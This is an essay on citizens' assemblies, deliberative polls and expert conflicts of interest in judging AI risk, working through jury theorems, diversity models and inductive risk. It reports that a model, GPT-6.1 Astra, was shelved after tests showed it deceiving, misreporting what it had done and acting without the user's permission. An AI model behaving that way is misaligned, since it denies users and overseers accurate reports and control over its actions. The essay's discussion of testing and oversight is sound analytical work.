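# Public deliberation on AI risk and the role of experts with a stake

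## AI risk, deliberative bodies and experts with a stake

AI risk is the chance and size of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the knowledge about it comes from the few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and those companies also mostly decide when a model is safe enough to release. One proposal is to give part of the judging to ordinary citizens. A lottery picks a group that mirrors the population, and its members get time to study evidence and question experts before reporting their conclusions. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. Its supporters expect better judgement from it than from an opinion poll, a ministry or a committee of experts. They may be right about some parts of the subject and wrong about others. One difficulty is that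 many of the best-informed experts work for firms whose income depends on how the risk is judged.

### Likelihood, acceptability and trust

"How risky is AI?" combines three questions: how likely a given harm is and how bad it would be, how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits, and whom people should trust to assess the risk and act on it.

Professional risk managers already separate how likely a harm is from whether the risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence, which it adapts from international standards. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, identifies what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm, and then compares the estimates with the criteria. The estimates cannot supply the criteria, because two people can agree that the chance of disaster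 is one in a thousand and still disagree about whether to accept it.

A decision OpenAI faced in September 2026 shows the difference. The company had planned an October launch for GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model designed to handle more complex tasks without human help, but shelved it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said Astra fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system follows human intent. The model showed more deception than its predecessor, at times misreporting what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

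Estimating the likelihood of harm from releasing Astra requires knowing how often the testers saw this behaviour, under what conditions, and how well behaviour in a test predicts behaviour when millions of people use the model. Engineers, statisticians and security specialists with access to the model need to do this work. An intelligent layperson could not do it from scratch in a weekend, but she might well notice if the specialists had no answer to an obvious objection.

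Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but no test can show where the bar for acceptability ought to be. That depends on what the model would be good for, who would benefit, who would suffer if it went wrong, and how people weigh the benefits against the harms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. Without disputing his facts, Austin (2026) replied in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected him to make that choice.

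Developers publish safety frameworks that are meant to set their risk standards in advance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces these frameworks to commitments that 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul, and describes them as industry-led. The frameworks can lack detail on the standards themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance, a statement of how much chance of harm it will accept. The reviewers found the developer's references to "acceptable" levels of risk "vague and discretionary", and asked for a maximum defined by probability and severity, such as lives lost or economic damage. Without such a maximum, an outsider has little way to tell whether a release follows from the company's own rules.

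Trust is a separate matter. If OpenAI had announced that Astra was safe, whether to believe it would depend on its record, its incentives, who could check the claim and what would happen to the company if the claim proved false. Rose's *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry to deal with AI guardrails. But independence is hard to establish. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, point out that evaluators will not reassure a rival if the labs engage them and define the thresholds they judge against. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta and now directs a governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, worries about what happens after the testing. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI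 Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

An AI developer's knowledge makes it better placed than others to estimate how likely a harm is, but gives it no special authority on whether the risk is acceptable. On questions of trust, the deliberative body is assessing the developer itself.

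### How a mini-public works

The procedure is fairly standard by now. Chwalisz's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* reports on 289 cases from 1986 to 2019, collected by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In each, a public authority convened a randomly selected group for at least one full day. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, using the same collection, report that the groups met for an average of 3.7 days over about six and a half weeks.

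A deliberative body usually begins with sortition, the choice of members by lottery, most often in two stages. Organisers send invitations to a random slice of the population, around 30,000 for some national processes. They then draw again from the people who accept, adjusting this draw so that the group matches the census on age, gender, region and some measure of income or education. Because the second draw can only pick from volunteers, a group may match the census perfectly and still contain too many people who already care about the subject. Some organisers correct for this. Climate Assembly UK, in 2020, also balanced its members by how concerned they were about climate change, while the French climate convention of the same period used demographics alone. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė warn that adjusting for opinion can look like rigging the result. Worry about AI is a likely reason to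 accept an invitation, so an assembly on AI risk would have to choose between having too many worried members and appearing to rig the result.

Members then learn by reading a briefing and hearing witnesses give evidence. Experts presented and took questions in 79% of the OECD cases, and in 48% members had introductory reading before the first meeting. Only 35% gave members the right to request more information or invite their own speakers. Whoever writes the briefing and picks the witnesses therefore has a good deal of influence over what members come to believe. For that reason, the OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* call for a neutrally worded question, public disclosure of funding, a wide range of evidence and protection of members from lobbying. They also call for a team at arm's length from the convener, the body that commissions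 the process, to organise it.

After hearing the witnesses, members discuss the issue, mostly in small groups, where trained facilitators try to make sure that everyone speaks. Members compare options, argue about the trade-offs and may change their minds. The next step depends on the type of deliberative body.

Members of a citizens' assembly vote on a final report of recommendations, often with a minority report for those who disagree, and the government responds. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018, with 100 members, worked this way, and its report on abortion led to a referendum. Česnulaitytė reports in *Models of representative deliberative processes* that the average assembly had 90 members and met for 18.8 days over about eleven months, based on only six cases.

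A deliberative poll is bigger and much quicker than an assembly, averaging 226 people and 1.6 days, and participants don't have to agree on anything. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, originated it in 1988. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, a random sample answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, and gathers for a weekend to work out questions in small groups and put them to competing experts and politicians. Participants then answer the original questionnaire again, and the result is the change in their answers. Some deliberative polls add a control group. For America in One Room, a 2019 event in Dallas, the organisers picked delegates and a control group by the same sampling method and, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of such projects, sent both groups the briefing materials. If only the delegates'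 views changed, the reading alone is unlikely to be the cause. An assembly's report has no such comparison. However, a poll follows a rigid script, so participants cannot reshape the question, and it produces percentages rather than the worked-out proposals that come from an assembly.

An ordinary opinion poll also uses a sample that mirrors the public, but it has no learning stage. Most people have little reason to study an issue when their one opinion won't change the outcome, which social scientists call rational ignorance. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place. That figure is useful, but it doesn't show how many of them would still favour a pause after hearing the strongest case against it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, is right that polls give only broad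 indicators of how people may judge particular proposals.

Anyone may contribute to an open consultation, at any length, but the people who do are disproportionately older, male, well educated and affluent, alongside organised groups with the most to lose. Having more contributors does not correct this imbalance. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore (2026) proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through the AI companies' own chatbots, because she thinks nothing else is fast enough. She concedes that the contributors might be unrepresentative and that an interested party's model would turn their answers into a text, and she wants slower assemblies to correct or replace the result.

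### Accuracy and legitimacy

Supporters of mini-publics tend to claim that they produce both better decisions and more legitimate ones. The OECD's *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* lists "better policy outcomes" alongside greater legitimacy for officials who have to make hard choices. A judgement is accurate if it matches how things are, or how they turn out. A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it even when they would have chosen differently. Either is possible without the other. Voters can legitimately elect an incompetent leader, and a secret committee might estimate a danger perfectly while having no right to decide what everyone else must put up with.

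Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė make two claims that need different evidence. The first, that a diverse group decides better than a group of experts, whose members tend to draw on similar information and reinforce one another's views, is about the quality of decisions, which researchers can test. The second, that people trust a lottery because it is hard to cheat, is about legitimacy. Their finding that public authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of the 55 cases with data doesn't directly support either claim. It shows that the recommendations influenced governments, which can also act on bad advice.

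It is easy to confuse the claim that deliberation is fair with the claim that it improves people's grasp of the issues. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI chatbots, most of them about policy and a control group about travel. On 65 proposals, the policy conversations tended to shift opinion in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. The researchers defend the deliberative poll as a standard of fair process that people can accept without first agreeing on the right answer, which seems sensible. But they also read the match as a sign that the chatbots' effects are "broadly epistemically desirable", or roughly, good for people's grasp of the issues. That follows only if deliberation itself improves people's grasp of the issues, which their comparison does not test. In a 2011 South Korean deliberative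 poll, the share of participants who wanted the country to have nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34% after they deliberated, but the poll could not measure whether they ended up nearer the right answer.

Accuracy also means different things for different questions. Estimates of how likely a harm is can be right or wrong, although for the worst harms the answer might come too late for anyone to score the forecasts. Views on whether a risk is acceptable may have no comparable fact to match, but they can still be inconsistent or rest on false beliefs, and discussion might correct these problems. Judgments about whether to trust a source fall in between, because people can check its earlier statements against later events.

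Practitioners mostly ask citizens to deliberate about values rather than technical questions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* would have assemblies decide how much risk a society will bear, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately, but leaves the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists. Guidance from the Kettering Foundation, which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce, rules out issues that are solely technical, that need only a yes or no, or that demand an immediate response. "Should OpenAI release Astra next month?" fails at least two of these tests, while "How much risk of this kind may a company impose on everyone else?" would be suitable. This division between values and technical questions is probably too neat, because people who set a limit on risk need some idea of how likely the harm is, and they will get that idea from witnesses.

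### What developers know and what they stand to gain

Developers hold test results, training details and plans that outsiders lack. Astra's testers worked inside OpenAI, and the public learned of the deception from a newspaper report and from what the company's safety chief chose to disclose. Training details help outsiders judge whether a model that passed a test will behave as well in use, or passed only because its training resembled the test. Plans show what developers intend to build next, how soon, and with how much human supervision. A mini-public that excludes developers loses most of this information, but one that invites them takes evidence from interested experts, people with relevant knowledge who also gain or lose by what others conclude.

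A company selling a model may play down its dangers, but it can also benefit from warning about them. Warnings advertise how powerful the product is, and strict rules may burden a rich incumbent less than a newcomer. Bogen and co-authors cautioned against such "regulatory moats" in a September 2026 paper. A listener therefore cannot correct for the bias by always assuming that the truth is a bit worse than the developer admits. Employees also do not always share their employer's interest. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned that month and accused both of "gambling with our lives", though he added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals (Eunews, *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road*, 2026).

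By early October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress on AI, backed by Altman and Elon Musk. President Trump had dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and Landemore and Tang were proposing a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI. California and dozens of countries wanted compulsory audits. But lawmakers were still learning what an AI evaluator does, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

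### Evidence that could settle parts of the dispute

Mathematical and philosophical theory can establish when a group should judge better than its members, which tasks belong to citizens and which to experts, and how much a listener can learn from an adviser with a stake. Evidence is needed to tell whether real groups and advisers meet those conditions. Controlled experiments help most when the researchers know the right answer, because they can then check whether discussion moved people towards it. Other experiments, and the records of professions where conflicts of interest are common, can show how much a stake biases advice and whether disclosing it helps.

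Evidence about AI itself is harder to score. Forecasting tournaments and structured debates can compare specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction. Both groups' forecasts of near-term events can be scored, but their estimates of the chance of extinction will not be. Surveys measure how far the public, independent experts and company staff disagree but cannot establish who is right. Citizens' panels on AI show what people recommend once they have studied the subject. Comparing panels run by public bodies and universities with those that developers ran or paid for may give some sense of the convener's influence.

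For older technologies, enough time has passed to compare some of what lay panels and industry experts said with what happened, although the cases are few and not a random sample. The public record of AI developers can also be used to check whether the companies that would supply the witnesses have done what they said they would do, which no laboratory study can show.

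## Theory: when a group judges better than its members

The oldest mathematical argument for trusting a group over a single judge comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as "Will this safeguard fail within a year?" Every member has the same probability p of voting for the correct answer, and the majority decides. If n, the number of members, is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

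P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k members vote correctly, and the sum covers every k that makes a majority. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if p is above one half and members vote independently, P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

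Members don't need much individual skill for the group to judge well. If each is right with probability 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, a majority vote is right 63% of the time in a group of 11, about 84% in a group of 101, and more than 99% in a group of 1,001. So a group of 101 such members is right more often than one expert who is right 80% of the time. Their separate mistakes tend to cancel out, and their shared slight lean towards the truth adds up.

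*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original conditions. The group chooses between two options by majority rule, and each member picks one. Members are equally competent, do better than chance, and are not influenced by each other or from outside. If each member's chance of being right, p, is 0.45 instead of 0.55, the majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) adds that without specific evidence of voters' competence, the theorem's conditions are very unlikely to hold. That evidence is mostly missing for AI risk. Nobody has shown that the typical citizen or engineer is right more often than not about what AI will do in 2040.

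Competence also depends on how specific the claim is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a climate panel whose members may easily recognise that temperatures will rise, but not that they will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees. Similarly, a citizens' panel could have a fair chance of being right about whether AI fraud will increase, but very little chance of recognising the correct probability of extinction. The question of how much risk people should accept may have no correct answer, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

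### When everyone reads the same briefing

A mini-public violates the independence condition by design, because its members read the same briefing and hear the same witnesses. Suppose the briefing is sound with probability 0.7 and misleading otherwise. Each member is right with probability 0.6 after a sound briefing and 0.4 after a misleading one, and members vote in secret without influencing each other.

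Condorcet's formula gives a majority vote of 101 members a 98% chance of being right after a sound briefing and a 2% chance after a misleading one. The overall probability is therefore 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 69%. Adding members pushes the 98% towards 100% and the 2% towards zero, so no group can exceed 70%, whatever its size. The group still does better than a single member, who is right 54% of the time. But a majority vote of 1,001 fully independent members with the same 54% accuracy would be right more than 99% of the time.

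*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) explains why secret voting doesn't make opinions independent. Two people's opinions can be correlated even if neither affects the other, because something else affects both. In one example, jurors see more good in the defendant when the weather is sunny. Learning that one juror favours acquittal is then some evidence that it is sunny, and so that the other jurors favour acquittal too. Opinions become independent only when all of these common causes are held constant. Under some common causes, such as lying witnesses, most people will get the answer wrong.

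They turn this into a theorem by dividing problems into easy ones, which each member gets right with probability p, and hard ones, which each member gets right with probability 1 − p. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of problems that are easy. In the briefing example, that share is 70%. If most problems are hard, larger groups do worse than smaller ones.

An earlier paper, *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004), shows that even a large majority may prove little. In its model, the state of the world affects the votes only through evidence that all jurors share. Someone who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit would naturally infer that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably get it wrong too. Adding jurors brings the verdict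 closer to the best reading of the evidence, but it can't improve the evidence. Depending on how often evidence misleads and on the standard of proof, even a unanimous jury of ten million may fail to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. With the figures from the briefing example, someone who starts at even odds and learns that all 101 members agree should be only about 70% confident that they are right.

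A persuasive individual can have the same effect as a shared briefing. According to *Bridging Dependence*, models of dependence between voters usually add an opinion leader. Suppose that members who would otherwise be right 55% of the time each copy the leader's view with probability 0.1. When the leader is wrong, each member is right with probability 0.9 × 0.55, or 49.5%. Because this is below half, the majority of a large enough group will almost always be wrong too. Even this small amount of deference therefore leaves a large assembly only about as accurate as its leader.

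Evidence about advanced AI often comes from a single source. An assembly considering whether OpenAI should have released Astra would need the company's test results. A critical academic might interpret those results differently, and a journalist might highlight some that the company had played down, but if the tests missed something important, all three could be wrong together. AI developers can also afford extensive advertising and promotional campaigns, which *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) lists among the common influences that make votes move together.

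Adding independent evidence would improve an assembly's judgment more than adding members. Suppose organisers split a very large assembly into three equal parts and gave each part a different briefing, each with its own independent 0.7 chance of being sound. The majority would be right whenever at least two briefings were sound, which happens 78% of the time. Five such briefings would raise the figure to 84%. But if all five relied on the same developer's data, and any flaw in that data made all five unsound, the figure would drop back to 70%. Counting the witnesses, or even checking that they disagree, is therefore a poor test of whether an assembly has heard enough. A better test is how many of them could have discovered the same mistake separately.

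Discussion might still help, since it can make members better at judging as well as more alike. In their *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann conjecture that it usually does, because members share sources that only some of them had before. On this model, though, an assembly uses its time better by questioning its evidence than by absorbing it more thoroughly. If discussion raises members' accuracy after a sound briefing from 0.6 to 0.8, the group of 101 gains only about one percentage point, because its majority was almost always right in those cases anyway. If members' questions exposed half of the misleading briefings, and most members then voted correctly, the ceiling on the group's accuracy would rise from 70% to 85%.

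Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a reason to expect easy problems to outnumber hard ones. A voter who found that she was wrong more often than right on yes-or-no questions could reverse her opinions from then on. But she can do this only if she finds out that she was wrong. People can learn from outcomes when the question is whether a new model will cause a certain kind of accident within six months. Neither they nor the experts can learn this way whether AI will cause human extinction this century. A group could lean the wrong way on that question indefinitely, and adding members would make a wrong majority more likely.

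### Can diversity beat ability?

Condorcet's voters only cast votes, but a more recent argument for groups is about people who improve on each other's ideas. Hong and Page (2004) imagine an organisation with a hard problem and 1,000 capable applicants. It can hire the 20 who scored highest on a test or 20 chosen at random. Their paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describes conditions under which the random 20 do better.

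In their simulation, a problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and the aim is to find a high value. A solver is a rule with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points those distances ahead, moves if it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. In a group, each solver starts where the last one got stuck, and the search ends when no solver can find an improvement. When steps could be up to 20 points long, a group of the ten individually best solvers reached an average value of 93.5, while a group of ten random solvers reached 96.1. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

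Their theorem is a formal version of this and has four main assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the search has not yet reached the best solution, at least one solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

With probability one, there are then group sizes at which a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger pool. A large enough random group will contain every kind of solver, so it never gets stuck. If the pool is also large enough, the group of best solvers will consist entirely of copies of the single best one, and can still get stuck where that solver does.

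Landemore, who now proposes a global assembly on AI, used this result in a general defence of democracy. Romaniega (2023), a hostile critic, quotes her argument at length in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. She argues that because nobody can predict what mix of problems a country will face, nobody can say in advance whose way of thinking it will need, and that including everyone on equal terms brings in the widest range. She takes Hong and Page's work to suggest that this range contributes more to a group's success than its members' individual ability, and that under their conditions a random group of people who think differently beats "a bunch of Einsteins". She concludes that deliberation among everyone, followed by a majority vote, should produce better solutions than rule by a few, and that random selection should replace the election of representatives.

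The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the theorem on several grounds in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found a counterexample with four possible solutions, two of them equally good, where solvers switch between the tied options and never reach the best one. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, so the error is not very serious. Her more damaging objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial. She illustrates the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will very probably produce a group that includes all six. Ten thousand throws will produce at least fifty copies of the best solver, and these copies make up the entire "high-ability" group. The extra copies add nothing because they all do the same thing. Thompson notes that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten skilled people would be unlikely to do.

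Page replied that the counterexample broke a condition in his book, that some solvers can always find a solution of higher value. Romaniega objects that the book's wording doesn't require this. On the charge of triviality, Hong and Page had already conceded in 2004 that their simple version trivialises some of the assumptions. They wrote that the best solvers are identical in that version only because the set of solutions is finite, and that in a more general version they are merely similar. That is a fair reply to the complaint about clones, but it doesn't show that human experts are similar enough, or lay people capable enough, for the result to apply to them.

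The simulation is harder to dismiss because Thompson reproduced its result. But she found that groups picked for maximum diversity did worse than the median of 200 random groups, and concluded that the benefit came from randomness. Daniel Singer defended the diversity interpretation in 2019, arguing that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity. He has a point, because Hong and Page's measure compares rules position by position, so it treats the steps 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different. Reijula and Kuorikoski also reran and analysed the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022). They accept that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but conclude that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

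Expertise also gives almost no advantage in the simulated problem. Each point's value is random, so knowing one part of the circle doesn't help a solver predict the rest, and in one typical run the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. An engineer surely has a much larger advantage over a layperson in understanding how a model behaves. Romaniega shows how much the result depends on its assumptions by proving an opposite theorem. If a diverse group loses a little ability, so that one member can undo another's progress, a less diverse but more able group does better. He doesn't claim that his theorem describes real societies either.

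Landemore's argument from uncertainty doesn't depend on the theorem, and it has some force for a permanent legislature that must deal with whatever issues arise. It is weaker for an assembly on AI risk, where organisers know the subject in advance and can reasonably guess who understands it.

Hong and Page's solvers can also all recognise a better solution when they see one, which forecasters cannot do. Some work on AI risk is like this. A teacher might think of a way for pupils to misuse a chatbot that its designers had missed, and the designers could see that she was right as soon as she explained it. A diverse assembly could well be good at finding such gaps in a safety plan. Estimating the chance of extinction is different, because if one member says 2% and another says 20%, nobody can check which estimate is better.

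Averaging the estimates doesn't get around this. By another of Page's results, the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of a group's average estimate exactly equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, measured as the variance of their estimates. Landemore took this to mean that an extra unit of diversity reduces the group's error by as much as an extra unit of ability. Romaniega points out that the two terms aren't independent. Suppose the true figure is 10 and two members both say 14. The group's squared error is 16 and its diversity is zero. If they say 10 and 18 instead, diversity rises to 16, but the average squared error rises from 16 to 32, so the group's squared error is still 16. Disagreement helps only if it brings the average closer to the truth, which it won't do if the group as a whole leans too high or too low.

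### Polarisation and balance

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization*, first circulated in 1999, that a deliberating group predictably moves further in the direction its members already favoured. On this account, a group that begins moderately worried about a technology ends up very worried, and a moderately relaxed group ends up complacent.

Sunstein gives two main explanations. The first is that members hear only the arguments that someone in the group already knows. Suppose seven of ten people think some danger is serious, and each of the ten knows a different argument for their own side. After an open discussion, everyone has heard seven arguments for worry and three against, so even the three sceptics have reason to move. If the lottery had picked seven sceptics, the group would have moved the other way on the same facts. The second explanation is that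 people want their peers to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they learn where the group stands. He has also written, with the psychologist Reid Hastie, about cascades, in which early speakers sway later ones, who keep their own doubts to themselves. The group then hears many judgements that sound separate but mostly repeat the first few.

If the worried group is right to be worried, polarisation may bring it closer to the truth. But on Sunstein's account the shift depends on where the members started, so an observer can't treat it as a sign that they have learned something.

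Fishkin replies that Sunstein's account describes unstructured talk among people who mostly agree, and that the design of a deliberative poll guards against polarisation. Random selection brings in people who disagree, the balanced briefing supplies arguments that nobody in the room would have raised, and moderators stop a few people from dominating. Participants are also under less pressure to conform, because the final questionnaire is confidential and nobody has to agree on a verdict. Sunstein largely accepts that design can prevent polarisation. The remaining dispute is partly about how well these safeguards work, which experiments can test.

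In theory, Fishkin's safeguards deal well with the example of the ten people. If the briefing supplies five good arguments on each side, it matters little who brought which. However, the arguments now depend on whoever wrote the briefing, so a shared source again limits how well the group can judge. A balanced briefing can also mislead. If the evidence on a question favours one side eight to two, giving five arguments for each side will push people away from the truth. On a well-studied subject, organisers can often correct for this by following the weight of scientific opinion. But experts disagree widely about the long-run dangers of AI, and some of them work for developers, so organisers would already need to know much of the answer to choose the right balance.

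Random selection has a similar limit. It protects against a room full of enthusiasts or pessimists, but even a perfect sample of the public will reproduce any mistake that most of the public makes. If people have picked up the same wrong idea of AI from the same films and headlines, disagreement within the room won't correct it unless somebody brings in outside evidence.

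## Theory: dividing the work between citizens and experts

If a group's judgment can't be much better than its evidence, it may be a mistake to ask citizens to weigh technical evidence at all. Many democratic theorists would have citizens choose society's aims and leave experts to work out how to achieve them. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano set out a detailed version of this division in his chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012).

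Christiano wants citizens to be "in the driver's seat". They choose society's basic aims, meaning the things people value for their own sake, the trade-offs between them, and any limits on how the state may pursue them. Legislators bargain over competing aims, and officials and scientists look for ways to achieve them. On AI, citizens might decide how much extra danger they would accept for faster medical research, and engineers would estimate how much danger a particular model adds.

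His main reason is that people learn about values and their own interests in everyday life, while few also have time to learn economics or machine learning. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, adds that although some people surely think about aims better than others, a diverse society has no uncontroversial way to identify them.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher applies a similar division to choosing scientific research. He imagines representatives of every perspective in society learning from experts what research might achieve, then discussing it until they understand one another's needs. He calls science "well ordered" if its actual agenda matches what they would choose. The representatives learn some science before deciding what they want, which seems more realistic than fixing the aims first. Someone who wants faster AI development for the sake of new medicines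 may want it less after learning that clinical trials cause most of the delay.

Under either version, citizens and politicians rely on findings they can't check. Christiano answers that experts act as a filter, ruling out theories that have almost no support among them. Politicians may choose among the rest, even without fully understanding why experts accept them. For this to work, some experts must share the citizens' aims, as members of the same party or campaign group often do. Knowledge must also overlap, so that an engineer can explain a result to a policy analyst, who explains it to a journalist, who explains it to everyone else. Rival experts must have reasons to expose each other's errors, and those who mislead people must lose reputation or influence.

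AI developers meet these conditions poorly. Few outsiders know enough about unreleased models to translate or challenge what the developers say about them, and companies that compete for customers may still share an interest in avoiding costly rules. Christiano himself warns that agreement among experts may not be trustworthy if the experts don't care about the decision-maker's aims or have little incentive to produce the best analysis.

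The filter can also let too much through. If respected researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at anywhere from 1% to 20%, the filter rules out neither figure. Christiano accepts that a choice between theories with substantial expert support may be partly arbitrary. By 2019 he also thought his model was incomplete, because citizens need reasonable confidence that society is pursuing the aims they chose. If they choose a low level of AI risk, for example, they need some way to tell whether the risk is in fact low.

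### Value judgments inside the evidence

A deeper objection to the division between aims and facts is that experts can't establish the facts without making value judgments of their own. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that level of certainty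 was enough.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should report a probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. He argued this partly because one finding can serve many decisions, and a mistake would do more harm in some than in others. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 3%, a scientist must first accept the hypothesis that it is 3%, which again means deciding that the evidence is good enough. John Norton disagrees, writing in *Epistemic Virtues* that Rudner's paper "establishes no such thing".

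Rudner's answer does seem too quick, since people can be fairly confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. But scientists also have to decide how to record ambiguous observations before they have any probability to report. Douglas gives an example in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and kept a fourth group as a control. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams re-examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer.

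Counting too few doubtful slides as cancer makes dioxin look safer and encourages weak regulation, while counting too many encourages needless regulation. The choice between these errors depends partly on how much one cares about human health and how much about the economy. Industry sponsored a re-reading of the slides in the 1990s, and the results helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

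AI testers face the same kind of choice. Suppose they read 1,000 records of a model at work. In ten of them the model plainly misreports what it did, and in another 90 it leaves out something important, which might be deceptive or harmless. The testers could defend a deception rate of 1% or 10%. A tester employed by the developer might settle on the lower figure without being dishonest, because the consequences of delaying a product are more vivid to her than those of missing a danger.

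Douglas thinks it would be a disaster for good decisions if citizens interpreted the data themselves. She wants scientists to discuss these choices openly instead. For an assembly, that would mean asking for both figures and the rule the testers used to sort the doubtful cases. Some value judgments would remain in the evidence, but members could see whether the choice of rule affects their decision.

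### When disagreement about the facts matters

A simple rule shows when it does. Suppose that restricting AI costs C and would prevent a catastrophe that costs L. If the probability of catastrophe without the restriction is p, the restriction prevents an average loss of p × L. It is worth having if p × L > C, or

p > C / L.

In words, restrict if the probability of catastrophe exceeds the cost of restricting divided by the loss averted.

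Suppose that one expert puts the probability at 1% and another at 20%. If members of an assembly think the cost of restricting is 0.5% of the loss, they should restrict whichever expert is right. If they put the ratio at 5%, they should restrict only if the second expert is right. At 30%, they should allow the technology on either estimate. The experts' disagreement changes the decision only when the ratio falls between their two estimates. An assembly would therefore do well to discuss the ratio early, before it spends days on a forecasting dispute that might not affect its decision.

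The ratio depends on facts about what a restriction would cost as well as on values, and members also need to know how well the restriction would work. If it removed only a quarter of the risk, it would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points on the first expert's estimate and by 5 points on the second's. With a ratio of 0.5%, members would again need to know which expert was right. Some people will also reject the rule itself, because they think no company may impose even a 1% chance of catastrophe on others without their consent. Under Christiano's division, citizens are entitled to set such a limit.

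A developer and the public can also reach opposite decisions while agreeing about the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a delay would cost each of them $50 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the public $10 trillion. The developer is worth $1 trillion, which is the most its owners can lose. The ratio of the delay's cost to the catastrophe's is then 0.5% for the public and 5% for the company. If both believe the probability is 1%, the public should want the delay and the company should want to go ahead. The gap would narrow or reverse if a delay cost patients and other users much more than it cost the company. A developer that calls a risk "acceptably low" may therefore be applying its own ratio. An assembly would learn more from being told "1%", although an adviser with a stake might not report that figure honestly.

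### How laypeople can judge experts

When the experts' estimates do matter, citizens have to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, asks how a novice can have good reason to trust one of two experts who disagree without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* turns much the same list into questions for policymakers.

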